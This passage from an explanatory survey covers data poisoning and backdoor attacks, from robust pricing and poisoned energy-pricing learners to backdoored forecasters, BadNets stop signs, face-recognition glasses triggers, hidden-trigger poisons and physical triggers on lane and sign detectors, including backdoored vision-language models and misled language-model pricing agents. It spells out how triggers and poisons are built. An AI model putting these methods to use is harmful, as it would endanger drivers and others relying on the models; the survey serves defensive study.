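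### Measuring the loss of a seller who keeps learning

So far the shop has fitted its line once. Refitting as new sales come in gives it some protection, because even sales at the wrong price are accurate records of demand. Suppose it charges 7 for another 25 weeks and sells 30 units in each. Refitting with these records lowers the price to 6.37. The false records have less influence as accurate ones accumulate, unless the attacker keeps adding more.

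Economists and computer scientists measure the revenue lost to such mistakes as regret, which is what a seller would have earned by charging the best price from the start minus what it did earn. A shop that stays at 7 adds 40 to its regret each week, reaching 40,000 after 1,000 weeks, all because of ten false records. The theoretical question is whether a seller can learn in a way that limits its total regret based on the number of false records, however long it sells.

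Kalupahana, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Robust Pricing*, study the simplest version. Every buyer values the product at the same unknown amount $v^*$ between 0 and 1. In each of $T$ rounds the seller posts a price $p_t$, and the buyer buys if $p_t\le v^*$. The regret is

$$R_T=T\,v^*-\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t\,\mathbb{1}\{p_t\le v^*\}$$

where the symbol $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if there is a sale and 0 if not. The seller learns only whether a sale took place, and in up to $C$ rounds an adversary can make this report false. $C$ is the attacker's budget, given as a count.

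Without an adversary, the seller can find the value by repeatedly halving the range where it could lie. If a price of 0.5 sells, the value is at least that high, so the seller tries 0.75 next. One false report can ruin this search. Suppose the true value is 0.6 and the first report wrongly shows no sale at 0.5. The seller then tries only prices below 0.5, which all sell, so no later report reveals the mistake. The price settles just under 0.5, and the seller loses about 0.1 per round, or about 1,000 over 10,000 rounds.

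Kalupahana and colleagues fix the search by adding checks. Before each halving, the seller offers the item at each end of the current interval. A sale at the upper end, or no sale at the lower end, contradicts the interval, and the seller returns to the previous one. In the example, the buyer buys at 0.5, the upper end, so the search returns to the full range. Once the interval is narrower than $1/T$, a seller who knows $C$ keeps checking it until it has passed $C+1$ times. A wrong interval can pass a check only if the adversary uses a false report on that check, so after $C+1$ passes the interval must be right. The seller then charges the lower end from that point on.

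A seller who doesn't know $C$ can never be sure in this way. Checking the upper end of a correct interval also loses a sale nearly every time. The seller therefore checks that end at random, and less often the longer the interval has lasted.

No such method can avoid a loss proportional to $C$. Kalupahana and colleagues show this for sellers who choose prices by a fixed rule, using two markets. Buyers value the product at one third in the first market and two thirds in the second. For the first $C$ rounds, the adversary makes the second market look like the first, so the seller sets the same prices in both. A price of one third or less loses at least a third per sale in the second market, and any higher price sells nothing in the first. The seller therefore loses an average of at least a sixth per round in at least one of the markets.

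### Buyers who differ, and buyers who adapt

*Contextual Search in the Presence of Irrational Agents* (Krishnamurthy, Lykouris and colleagues, 2020) gave the first guarantees of this kind for products that differ. Its example is a platform such as Airbnb, which sets the price of an apartment from its location, cleanliness and other features. The apartment's value is a weighted sum of $d$ features, with unknown weights. Earlier methods ruled out a set of weights as soon as one answer contradicted it, so a single false answer could eliminate the true weights. The 2020 method rules out a set only when the number of answers contradicting it exceeds the assumed number of false answers. *Decoupling Corruption and Horizon in Robust Contextual Pricing* (Castiglioni and Stradi, 2026) later improved the bound for this setting.

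In both models, honest buyers of the same item all value it alike. Chen and Wang (2022), in *Robust Dynamic Pricing with Demand Learning in the Presence of Outlier Customers*, allow sales to vary at random around an unknown demand curve, as the shop's would. A share $\varepsilon$ of the periods is corrupted, and the customers in them can behave in any way at all. The regret bounds, without constant factors, are as follows:

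| Work | What the seller has to learn | Is the amount of corruption known? | Regret grows as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | Weights of $d$ features | No | $C\,d^3$ times powers of $\log T$ |
| Chen and Wang | A demand curve with random variation | No | $\varepsilon T+\sqrt T$, times powers of $\log T$ |
| Kalupahana and colleagues | One fixed value | Yes | $C+\log T$ |
| Kalupahana and colleagues | One fixed value | No | $C+\log^2 T$ |
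| Castiglioni and Stradi | Weights of $d$ features | No | $C\,d+d^2\log T+d\log^2 T$ |

In the first row, each corrupted round adds more to the bound the longer the seller trades. In the 2026 results, it adds a fixed amount. For a million rounds, $\log T$ is about 20 and $\log^2 T$ about 400, so not knowing $C$ costs the seller comparatively little. Castiglioni and Stradi also prove that the $\log^2 T$ term cannot grow more slowly without increasing the loss from corruption, even for a single fixed value.

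The constant factors matter in practice. Kalupahana and colleagues' proof for unknown $C$ allows one part of the regret alone to reach 44 times $C$. Regret can never exceed $T$, so the guarantee no longer limits it once about 2 per cent of the rounds are corrupted. The true regret may be much smaller, but the proof doesn't establish that.

Chen and Wang tested their method by simulation, with demand of $1-p$ at price $p$. They put the corrupted periods at the start, and in those periods customers bought 0.05 units whatever the price. When only 5 per cent of periods were corrupted, a standard pricing algorithm lost far more revenue than it did on clean data, and more data didn't reliably reduce the loss. The false demand was the same at every price, so it misled the algorithm into charging too much, as the flattened line did in the shop example. Chen and Wang's method held up well under corruption,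 but it did worse than the standard algorithm when there was none.

They also gave the standard algorithm an outlier detector, which fitted a line to past sales and discarded any new record too far from it. The detector found only 1 to 2 per cent of the corrupted records, and more than nine in ten of the records it flagged were genuine. TRIM had done far better in Jagielski and colleagues' experiments. One likely reason is that TRIM rechecks all the records at every step, whereas this detector compared each new record with a line initially fitted to corrupted data.

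All these bounds depend on the number of rounds in which buyers depart from the model, for whatever reason. They assume that most buyers behave as the model predicts, which is false if every buyer has learned to manipulate the prices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes sellers who set prices from features that buyers report about themselves. If buyers misreport to get a better price and the seller takes the reports as true, regret grows in proportion to $T$, and more data doesn't help. One remedy is to set prices without using the reports during some periods. Buyers then have no reason to misreport, and the seller can use the reports from those periods to estimate how much buyers distort them at other times.

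An attacker can also watch the prices and adjust. The pricing bounds hold even if the attacker chooses which rounds to corrupt after seeing the earlier ones. Proofs against such attackers are rarer for other kinds of learning. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, computed limits on the damage such attackers can do to estimates of an average and to linear classifiers. Like the pricing bounds, these results do not cover deep networks.

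### Energy prices learned by trial and error

Gunn, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Poisoning Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-Driven Energy Pricing*, attacked a system that sold energy in microgrids, small local networks whose members both use and produce power, for instance with solar panels. The system set its prices by reinforcement learning, which means it tried out prices, observed the resulting profit and adjusted its pricing rule. The controllers of the individual microgrids supplied the trajectories, which are records of what happened after each series of prices. The attacker had taken over a small fraction of these controllers.

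The learning system combines the trajectories into an estimate of the gradient, and the attacker alters some of them to reverse the estimate's direction. Suppose 95 honest trajectories each contribute +1 and five poisoned ones each contribute −10. The total is 45 instead of 100, so the system learns at less than half its normal speed. If the poisoned ones each contribute −20, the total is −5 and every step makes the prices worse.

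Gunn and colleagues found that poisoning a small fraction of the data slowed learning considerably, and that larger changes caused the pricing system to operate at a loss. Microgrid members paid more for energy, used their batteries less and had higher peak demand. The defence removes the trajectories with the most influence on the gradient. In the illustration, it would easily catch contributions of −20, but contributions of −1 would look no different in size from honest ones. An attacker limited to such small contributions could do little more than slow the system's learning.

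This attacker needs more access than a customer has, because someone has to break into the controllers. The method does not depend on the form of the pricing rule, so in principle it also threatens neural-network pricing rules.

### Deep networks that forecast demand

Most poisoning research on deep networks and demand has dealt with forecasting. A forecasting network takes recent history, such as hourly sales or electricity use, as input and predicts the values that follow. Its labels are later values of the same series, so an attacker who can edit the series controls both the inputs and the labels.

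Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BACKTIME*, built what they believe is the first backdoor for models that forecast several related series at once. The attacker picks some moments in the training data and changes the values around each one. Just before the moment goes a trigger, made by adding a small pattern to the last untouched value. Just after it goes the pattern that the model should learn to predict. For a shop with hourly sales of 200, the trigger might be 203, 198 and 204, followed by three hours at 230. A network trained on enough such passages learns to forecast a jump whenever the trigger appears. Its forecasts for histories without the trigger remain accurate.

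Lin and colleagues found that poisoning works best at moments when a clean model already predicts badly, much as rare words were the easiest to poison in SpamBayes. A second network designs the triggers within size limits and accounts for which series move together. People cannot easily judge whether a column of numbers looks natural, so the researchers used automatic anomaly detectors to test how well the triggers were hidden. They report that the attack worked on five datasets and against several kinds of deep network.

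Their main example is traffic, but the same method could apply to demand for goods or power. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (2026), which separates the trigger from its effect in time, lists power consumption among the uses at risk. Both attacks need a great deal of access, because the attacker must be able to edit the training series and later place the trigger in the live data. The attacker must also prepare the trigger before the hour in which it appears, because the system reads the data as they arrive. *BadTime* (2025) extends the approach to long-range forecasts and spreads the trigger over many input series. *TimeGuard* (2026), which proposes a defence, calls it unrealistic to assume that an attacker can alter so many series, because they usually come from separate sources.

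A wrong forecast of electricity demand leads a utility to run too many or too few power stations. *Data Poisoning* (2024), a review of threats to power grids, describes an attack that altered records of past load, past temperatures or both. It damaged forecasts in each case, even when detectors were in place. The review also describes an attack on a recurrent neural network that many customers train jointly so that each can keep its consumption data private. The attacker controls some participants and sends false model updates instead of false records. Joint training limits the influence of any one participant but gives an attacker more participants to compromise.

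An attacker can also mislead a load forecast without changing the training data. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019) gave trained models false values for the temperature data that a utility gets from an online weather service. They could push the forecasts up or down at will without knowing how the models worked. This kind of attack is called evasion, and its effect ends when the models receive correct temperatures again.

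### Drivers who log off together

The best-known manipulation of a pricing algorithm is also an attack on live inputs. Ride-hailing companies such as Uber and Lyft raise fares when there are too few drivers for the number of passengers. *Price Cycles in Ridesharing Platforms* (2022) cites a report that drivers at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, switched off their apps together for a minute or two, several times a night. The system registered a shortage and raised the fare, and the drivers then switched their apps back on to get the higher fare.

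This behaviour does not seem limited to one airport. *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility* (2020) uses a simple model to show why drivers as a group can gain from creating a shortage. According to *When Disclosure Is Compulsory* (2026), the 2020 paper documented unusual shortages at 137 locations worldwide. The 2026 paper also cites a theoretical result that a minimum fare would end the cycle of log-offs and surges.

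The drivers change the pricing rule's current input but not the rule itself, so the fare falls again once they are back online. *Market Signal Injection* (2026) studies a similar weakness in pricing agents built on language models. An attacker misleads these agents through the market information they read while setting prices.

The log-offs would become poisoning if a company trained a model on records of them. A model that predicts the supply of drivers might learn that drivers go offline at the airport late every evening, and raise fares at that hour even on nights when nobody logs off. A check for false entries would find nothing wrong, because the drivers really were offline. These studies contain no public evidence that a company has trained a model on such records and set wrong fares as a result.

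None of the research described here documents a poisoned pricing model in commercial use. The regression attacks used stored datasets, and the pricing bounds come from proofs and simulations. A real case would be hard to recognise from outside, because customers see only the price, and a price of 7 instead of 5 could equally reflect higher costs, a change of strategy or an accidental error in the model.

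## Stop signs read as speed limits after training on marked images

A backdoor changes a model's answers only for inputs that carry a trigger, whereas the false sales records changed the shop's price for every customer. Researchers first developed backdoor attacks for image recognition. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a detector that recognised ordinary stop signs but classified a stop sign with a yellow sticker as a speed limit sign.

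Gu and colleagues considered a customer who pays an outside firm to train a network or downloads one that is already trained. The supplier could alter any part of the training, but the researchers created their backdoors mainly by poisoning the training set.

### How a network learns the mark

To plant the backdoor, the attacker copies some training images of stop signs, puts the same small mark on each copy, labels the copies "speed limit" and adds them to the training set.

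A model with two classes is enough to show what training makes of these copies. Let $s$ be the evidence from the sign's shape, colour and lettering, positive if it points to a speed limit and negative if it points to a stop sign. Let $m$ be 1 if the mark is present and 0 if not, and let $w$ be the weight that the model gives to the mark. The model's probability for "speed limit" is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s+wm)}}$$

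Let $y$ be 1 if the label is "speed limit" and 0 if it is "stop". A training step on one image changes the weight by

$$\Delta w=\alpha\,m\,(y-p)$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. An unmarked image has $m=0$, so it leaves $w$ alone.

Suppose a clear stop sign has $s=-4$ and $w$ starts at 0. The model gives the sign a 2 per cent chance of being a speed limit. For a marked copy with the false label, $y-p$ is 0.98, so the training step increases $w$ by nearly the largest possible amount. After many such steps, $w$ might reach 8. The marked stop sign then scores $-4+8=4$, which gives it a 98 per cent chance of being a speed limit. The unmarked stop sign still scores $-4$, because $w$ is multiplied by zero.

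The marked copies also train the model towards reading red octagons as speed limits, but the clean stop signs counteract this. No clean image counteracts the change in $w$, because none carries the mark. Similarly, the supplier's name was easy to poison in the spam filter because it had never appeared in legitimate mail.

A real network has no ready-made input $m$ and must learn to find the mark in the pixels. Gu and colleagues first tested this on handwritten digits. The mark was one bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is dark in every clean image. They tried all 90 ways of making the network read one digit as another. The error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the attack failed on at most 0.09 per cent of marked digits. In a harder version, the mark made the network read each digit as the next one up, and this worked on more than 99 per cent of marked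 images. Some filters in the network's first layer appeared to respond only to the mark. The digit attack still succeeded when marked images made up just 10 per cent of the training set.

### The street-sign experiment

For street signs, Gu and colleagues used Faster R-CNN, a detector that picks out regions of a photograph that might contain an object and then classifies each one. The training data came from 8,612 images of American signs, classed as stop signs, speed limits or warnings. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note and placed at the bottom of the sign. The researchers pasted them in digitally and scaled them to the size of the sign, but could not tilt them to match its angle. They do not state what share of the sign images they poisoned, so the experiment does not show how small a share would work.

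| Trigger used in training | Accuracy on all clean signs | Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs | Marked stop signs classified as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 88.3% | not applicable |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

With the yellow square and the flower as triggers, overall accuracy stayed within one percentage point of that of a network trained without poisoned images. But accuracy on unmarked speed-limit signs fell with every trigger, and by 12 points with the bomb. A customer who checked each class separately would have had good reason to reject the network trained with the bomb.

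In a second attack, the researchers gave signs with the yellow square a random wrong label instead of a fixed one. The poisoned network then classified only 1.3 per cent of marked signs correctly. The unpoisoned network got 82.0 per cent of the same images right, so nearly all the damage came from the poisoned training rather than from the square covering part of the sign.

Gu and colleagues also stuck a Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The poisoned network classified the sign as a speed limit sign with 95 per cent confidence. This shows that a trigger pasted into training images by software can also work on a real object. The test used only one photograph of one sign, so it is weak evidence of how often a passing car would make the mistake.

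### Retraining for Swedish signs

Many developers use transfer learning, in which they take a network trained on other data and retrain only its last layer or layers. Gu and colleagues tested whether the backdoor would still work after such retraining. They took the American network trained with random wrong labels, kept the layers that pick out shapes and colours, and trained the three final layers from scratch on clean images of Swedish signs in five classes.

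The adapted poisoned network was 74.9 per cent accurate on clean Swedish signs, slightly better than the 72.7 per cent of an unpoisoned network adapted in the same way. With the trigger on the signs, the poisoned network's accuracy fell to 61.6 per cent, while the unpoisoned network's fell only to 70.2 per cent.

Retraining didn't remove the effect because it didn't change the part of the network that detects the trigger. In the last layer they kept, the researchers found three groups of neurons that were active only when the trigger was present, including on Swedish signs. The update rule above may explain why the new layers did not learn to ignore these neurons. Every Swedish training image has $m=0$, so training never corrects the weights attached to the mark, and they stay near their random starting values. This would also explain why the trigger did less damage to the Swedish network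 than to the American one, which classified only 1.3 per cent of marked signs correctly.

The larger 25 per cent drop in accuracy reported in the paper's abstract comes from a strengthened version of the attack. Before passing the network on, the researchers multiplied the weights leading into the trigger neurons by 20. Accuracy then fell to 45.1 per cent on marked Swedish signs and 68.3 per cent on clean ones. An attacker who can only add training images cannot rescale the weights in this way.

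In 2017, a customer could fairly easily have downloaded a poisoned network. Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular source of pre-trained networks. They found 22 model descriptions without a checksum, a code that lets users confirm that a file is the one its author published. One widely used model did not match its published checksum, probably through an oversight, and none of its 24 user comments mentioned the mismatch.

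### Glasses that unlock a face-recognition system

Later that year, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, showed that an attacker does not need to control the training. Their attacker knows neither the network nor the other training images and can only slip in a few pictures, as a dishonest member of a data-collection team might. They tested the attack on a face-recognition network trained from scratch on about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people. The network accepted an identification only when its confidence exceeded 85 per cent.

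The first attack added five copies of one person's photograph to the training data, each with slight random noise and labelled as somebody else. In all ten runs, the network identified the photograph, and 20 new noisy copies of it, as the wrong person. This attack is closer to targeted poisoning than to a backdoor, because it works only on near copies of one picture.

Chen and colleagues tested a trigger that anyone could wear. They pasted a pair of glasses onto photographs of many people and labelled every photograph with the same name. After training on 57 such pictures, the model gave that name to about 90 per cent of new faces with the glasses, while other glasses never set off the backdoor. Accuracy on ordinary faces stayed between 97.5 and 98 per cent, compared with 97.8 without poisoning.

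The 57 poisoned images were about one in 10,000 of the 600,000 training images, but they made up more than a tenth of the pictures under an average person's name, since each person had about 470 on average. The share under each name is the better measure of the attack's size because training drew the same number of pictures for every person.

The choice of glasses also mattered. Chen and colleagues tried pasting them into the training images at 20 per cent opacity, so that people checking the images would not notice them, and used full-strength glasses only when testing the trained network. Purple sunglasses still succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time with 57 poisoned images, but large black-framed reading glasses succeeded 7 per cent of the time. The researchers suggest that the sunglasses were easier to learn because they cover more of the area around the eyes. *Fine-Pruning* (2018)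 reproduced the sunglasses attack with 97.8 per cent accuracy on clean images and a 100 per cent attack success rate.

Retraining only the last layer of a network that someone else had trained on clean faces gave some protection. In this setup, attacks using clearly visible sunglasses succeeded 86 per cent of the time with 115 poisoned examples and 93 per cent with 230.

Real glasses worked less reliably than digitally pasted ones. Five friends of the researchers wore sunglasses and reading glasses, and the researchers photographed each person from five angles. The attack needed real photographs in the training set as well as digitally edited ones. For each test, the researchers left one person out and used the 20 photographs of the other four as poisons, along with as many as 180 edited images.

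With the sunglasses, two of the five people fooled the network in every photograph after 40 poisoned examples; the other three did not, even with 200. The reading glasses were less effective, although after 80 poisoned examples every wearer fooled the network from at least one angle. The attack also worked in some photographs taken so far from the side that the glasses were barely visible. Each person had only five photographs per pair, so a single photograph changes a success rate by 20 percentage points.

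### Why ordinary testing misses a backdoor

If no test image carries the trigger, $m$ is always 0, so the test result is the same whether $w$ is 0 or 8, however many images the test set contains. This is why the white squares in Khan and Abusager's experiments hardly changed clean accuracy.

A developer could add stickers to the test images, but this would probably reveal the backdoor only if one of the stickers resembled the attacker's. In the face-recognition network, only the attacker's chosen pair of glasses triggered the backdoor. Other methods search the training set or the finished network for signs of a trigger, with mixed success.

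### Poisons with correct labels

A person looking through the training images is more likely to catch the attack than a test is, because a stop sign labelled "speed limit" is plainly wrong. Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, measured how much such inspection helps, using CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes such as birds, dogs and aeroplanes. The 2017 attack was very effective on this set with only 75 marked and mislabelled images.

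Checking 50,000 images by eye is impractical, so researchers tested a way to narrow the search. They put 100 poisons in the training set, trained a separate classifier on 1,024 trusted images, and used it to rank the whole set by how badly each image fitted its label. The worst 300 included about 20 poisons, whereas a random 300 would include fewer than one on average. An inspector would very likely notice a problem, but deleting those 20 would leave 80 poisons, still more than the attack needed. To find the rest, the inspector would have to recognise the mark and search for it in the other images.

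An attacker can avoid false labels by marking only images that already belong to the class the attacker wants the model to choose. The simple version of this attack works poorly. Even when Tsipras and colleagues marked a quarter of the images in a class, the success rate passed 50 per cent for only one class out of ten.

In the two-class model, a clear speed-limit sign has $s=4$, so the model is already 98 per cent sure of the correct answer. If the attacker marks the sign and keeps the true label, $y-p$ is only 0.02, about a fiftieth of the push from a mislabelled stop sign, so learning the mark would barely reduce the network's error.

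Tsipras and colleagues therefore made the images harder to recognise before marking them. The more effective of their two methods slightly changes the pixels in whatever direction most increases the error of another network that the attacker has trained. People still see a bird, and the label is still "bird", but the victim's network is less able to detect the bird's usual features. If the change lowered $s$ from 4 to $-1$ in the two-class model, the push on $w$ would rise to 0.73.

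With 75 of these altered images, the attack succeeded more than half the time for half of the classes, and accuracy on clean images did not visibly change. The researchers also tested the poisoned images without the mark throughout training. The network kept misclassifying them, which confirms that it had learned to rely on the mark.

The mark could still give the attack away, so the researchers also tried a much fainter one. It shifted each pixel by 16 brightness levels out of 255 and needed about 300 images, or 0.6 per cent of the training set. An attacker can use a faint mark in training and a strong one later. When the faint mark succeeded more than 20 per cent of the time, the full-strength version almost always succeeded.

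### Poisons without a visible trigger

Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, left the mark out of the training images. Their method uses an image's features, the numbers a network computes for it just before the final decision layer. Two images that look quite different can have nearly the same features.

Suppose the attacker wants unicycles with a small coloured patch to be classified as partridges, one of the pairs in their experiments. Let $t$ be an ordinary picture of a partridge, $u$ a picture of a unicycle with the patch, and $\phi$ the function that computes features. The attacker looks for a poison $z$ that solves

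$$\min_{z}\;\lVert\phi(z)-\phi(u)\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert z-t\rVert_\infty<16$$

Every pixel in a poisoned image must stay within 16 brightness levels of the partridge image, so people see a correctly labeled partridge with no patch. But the model's final layer receives numbers much like those of a patched unicycle, labeled "partridge". Training on these images shifts the boundary between the classes, so the model classifies real unicycles with the patch as partridges. The researchers matched the poisoned images to many patched unicycles at once so that the attack would work on new pictures and with the patch in any position.

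The researchers added 100 poisoned images to 800 clean images of the attacker's class and retrained only the last layer of a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Over ten random pairs of classes, accuracy on clean images was 98.2 per cent, compared with 99.3 without poison. Accuracy on patched images fell from 98.7 to 43.7 per cent, although the patch covered less than 2 per cent of the picture. Hiding the trigger weakened the attack only slightly, since the 2017 method, with its visible patches and false labels, lowered accuracy to 42.4 per cent with the same number of poisoned images.

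These tests involved only two classes, and poisons made up a ninth of the class they were added to. In a classifier with 1,000 classes, 400 poisons gave a success rate of 36 per cent. The attack also depends on the victim's network computing the features the attacker planned for. In a version designed around an earlier layer, accuracy on patched images rose from 50.4 per cent when the victim retrained one layer to 64.6 per cent when the victim retrained three.

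In *Sleeper Agent*, Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021) report that this attack does not work on networks trained from scratch, where every layer changes. They developed a hidden-trigger attack that works on such networks, and demonstrated it on ImageNet and against networks whose design the attacker did not know.

Checking labels by eye is therefore a reasonable defence against the original attack but a poor one against later versions. Those are harder to carry out, because the attacker needs a surrogate model and has to compute each poisoned image instead of pasting in a sticker.

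### From pasted stickers to real roads

A pasted trigger looks nearly the same in every image, but a real sticker's appearance changes with the camera's distance, the viewing angle and the light. Li, Zhai and colleagues found in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020) that attacks become unreliable when the trigger's appearance or position differs from that in the training images. Tsipras and colleagues had the same problem with data augmentation, a routine step in which developers train on randomly flipped and cropped copies of their images. Augmentation made a mark in one corner almost useless. Repeating the mark in all four corners restored the attack, and augmentation then raised its success rate.

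Attackers can make a trigger work more reliably in the physical world by varying it in the poisoned images as much as it will vary in use. *Robust Backdoor Attacks against Deep Neural Networks in Real Physical World* (2021) tested face recognition under varied physical conditions, with 0.5 per cent of the training set poisoned. The ordinary attack succeeded less than 11 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent when the poisoned images included simulated physical changes to the trigger. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) tested seven everyday objects as triggers in 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers and found that the attack can be highly successful, but only with careful preparation.

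Street signs are probably harder targets than faces, because a car has to recognise them from far away. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FIGhost*, tested a physical trigger on current sign detectors. Their trigger is a sixth as wide as a square sign, so when the sign is 60 pixels wide in the camera image, the trigger is 10. At three times the distance, the sign is 20 pixels wide and the trigger about 3, which leaves the network little to recognise.

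Yuan and colleagues used a small heart in fluorescent ink as their trigger, which is invisible until someone shines ultraviolet light on it. This lets the attacker choose when to activate the trigger, whereas a sticker affects every passing car and stays behind as evidence. To prepare the network for real conditions, they photographed the glowing heart at different distances, in different daylight and under stronger and weaker ultraviolet light. They used video software to generate the steps in between and pasted the results onto training images of signs. Depending on the labels given to these images, the network learned to miss a sign, misread it, or detect a stop sign on a blank board.

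The researchers attacked vision-language models in the same way. These models answer questions about pictures in words, and developers have begun to consider them for driving. The researchers trained them on questions about what the sign is and what the car should do, paired with altered answers. They report that the attack worked in physical tests on several current detectors and vision-language models, even when the surroundings changed.

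The attacker in this study has full control of the training and publishes the finished model for others to download. That is a much stronger position than being able to add pictures to somebody else's training set. The training minimises a weighted sum of two losses,

$$\lambda\,L_{\text{clean}}+(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{backdoor}}$$

and the attacker sets $\lambda$, and with it how much the marked images count. Someone who can only contribute data has no such control and can give the marked images more weight only by adding more of them. The study is good evidence that current sign recognisers can learn a physical trigger. It does not establish how many poisoned photographs would teach one to a network that a car maker trains itself.

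## Lane detection, driving policies and the rest of the self-driving system

Other software in a self-driving car combines the reading of a stop sign with further information, plans a path and controls the steering and brakes, so a misread sign does not by itself send the car through a junction. The harm a poisoned component can do depends on its place in this chain and on how the later stages handle its mistakes.

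### From the sensors to the brakes

*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes the usual processing steps in a self-driving system. The vehicle records its surroundings with cameras, radar, ultrasonic sensors and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Software cleans and synchronises the data and may merge the output of several sensors (sensor fusion). Perception software then finds objects and lanes, tracks the objects and predicts how they will behave. Planning software uses the results to choose a path, and control software turns the path into steering, throttle and brake commands.

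Learned models do much of the perception, and in some systems they also choose the manoeuvre. In an end-to-end system, a single learned policy (a rule that picks an action for every situation) turns sensor data directly into steering and throttle commands. Other systems use a world model to predict how the scene ahead will develop, and a second model uses that prediction to plan the path.

A poisoned perception model gives false information to a planner that may otherwise work well. A different kind of attack, which leaves the training data unchanged, gives some idea of how often such an error affects braking. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) simulated two cars that share lidar data, one of which sends false data while driving. The false data made a stopped vehicle that slightly blocked the other car's lane appear to be out of the way. The victim car ran a complete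 set of driving software and reacted to what it perceived.

In four of the ten cases, the victim braked late, with less than 1.5 seconds to a collision instead of 2.6. In the worst case, it was still moving at 22 km/h with 0.1 seconds left. Ten cases is a small sample, and a detector that missed the other vehicle entirely might do more harm than one that misplaced it by up to half a metre. Still, an attack success rate measured on a detector's output is clearly not a crash rate.

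### Two traffic cones beside the lane

Lane detection locates the edges of a car's lane. In *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2022) planted a backdoor in lane detectors, using two traffic cones as the trigger. One cone stands upright and the other lies beside it, in the neighbouring lane near the boundary. Drivers often see cones, but the researchers found no such arrangement in common traffic datasets. They assume an attacker who works for a company that supplies or labels images and who does not know what kind of lane detector the customer will train.

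The experiment used a public set of 3,626 training images. The researchers added the cones to between 20 and 100 of these and redrew the lane boundary in each so that it led into the left lane. They trained four detectors of different designs and tested each on 50 images with the cones and the same 50 without them. They measured the angle between the true direction of travel and the direction implied by the detected lane. The table gives the average angle when the cones were present.

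| Lane detector | No poison | 20 poisoned images | 100 poisoned images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 1.2° | 22.3° | 24.6° |
| LaneATT | 0.9° | 24.6° | 25.4° |
| UltraFast | 0.8° | 15.8° | 20.8° |
| PolyLaneNet | 3.1° | 23.4° | 24.6° |

Twenty poisoned images, about 0.6 per cent of the training set, caused most of the error. When no cones were present, the poisoned detectors were about as accurate as clean ones. The researchers calculated the angle from points in the camera image, so an error of 20 degrees does not mean the car would turn 20 degrees. In the examples they show, with errors of 31 to 39 degrees, the detected lane led into the neighbouring one.

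Anyone who checked these images would see that the lane boundary was wrong. Han and colleagues therefore designed a second version, which exploits the fact that developers shrink images before training. Many scaling functions calculate each pixel of the small image from only a few pixels of the large one, so an attacker who changes those few can control what the small image shows. Let $s_0$ be a picture of a right-hand bend and $s_1$ a shrunken picture of a left-hand bend with the cones. The attacker looks for an image $s^*$ that solves

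$$\min_{s^*}\;\lVert s^*-s_0\rVert_2+\lVert \mathrm{scale}(s^*)-s_1\rVert_2$$

At full size, the poisoned image $s^*$ looks like the right-hand bend, has no cones and is correctly labelled. After scaling, the network receives a left-hand bend with cones, still labelled as a right-hand bend. Average errors were between 21 and 35 degrees. The attacker has to know the scaling function, but only a few are in common use, and the attacker could prepare poisoned images for each. A developer could catch this version of the attack by inspecting the images after scaling, but few developers have any other reason to do so.

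Han and colleagues also drove two research vehicles, a Baidu Apollo car and a smaller unmanned ground vehicle, in a car park and on an ordinary road. With the second version of the attack, the smaller vehicle misidentified a right-hand bend as a left-hand one, turned left and hit the trees beside the road. This is the strongest evidence in the section that poisoned training data can cause a wrong manoeuvre, because it comes from a physical vehicle. The researchers report individual runs without saying how many they attempted, so the test doesn't show how reliable the attack is.

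A backdoor in a lane detector may not be very reliable in traffic. *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier attacks lose much of their effect as the viewpoint, weather and light change. The paper instead uses a shapeless patch that resembles mud on the road or the lens as its trigger, and reports an average gain of 25.15 per cent in attack success rate over other attacks. But mud is much more common than a carefully arranged pair of cones, so this backdoor might also be triggered by accident and discovered during testing.

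### Cars that the detector no longer finds

A lane detector with a backdoor reports a lane in the wrong place, but an object detector can fail more simply by reporting nothing. Its label for each training image is a list of boxes, each with a position and a class such as "car" or "pedestrian". *BadDet* (2022) describes four ways to plant a backdoor by altering this list. The attacker can add a box where there is no object, change the class of one object, change the class of every object, or remove an object's box.

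To make cars disappear, the attacker puts a trigger on some cars in the training set and deletes their bounding boxes. Training then penalises the detector for finding those cars, so it learns to treat a car with the trigger as background. A missing box is less suspicious than a wrong class, since an annotator can easily overlook a car. *BadDet+* (2026) presents a stronger version of the attack and reports that it is more robust than earlier ones under realistic conditions. It also notes that researchers have published few backdoor attacks on object detectors and even fewer effective defences.

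Lidar detectors have the same weakness. *MOBA* (2025) uses an 8-by-12-inch metal plate, painted with titanium dioxide and fixed to a car's rear window. In the training data, the researchers represented the plate as a thin flat patch of lidar points and deleted the bounding box of the car carrying it.

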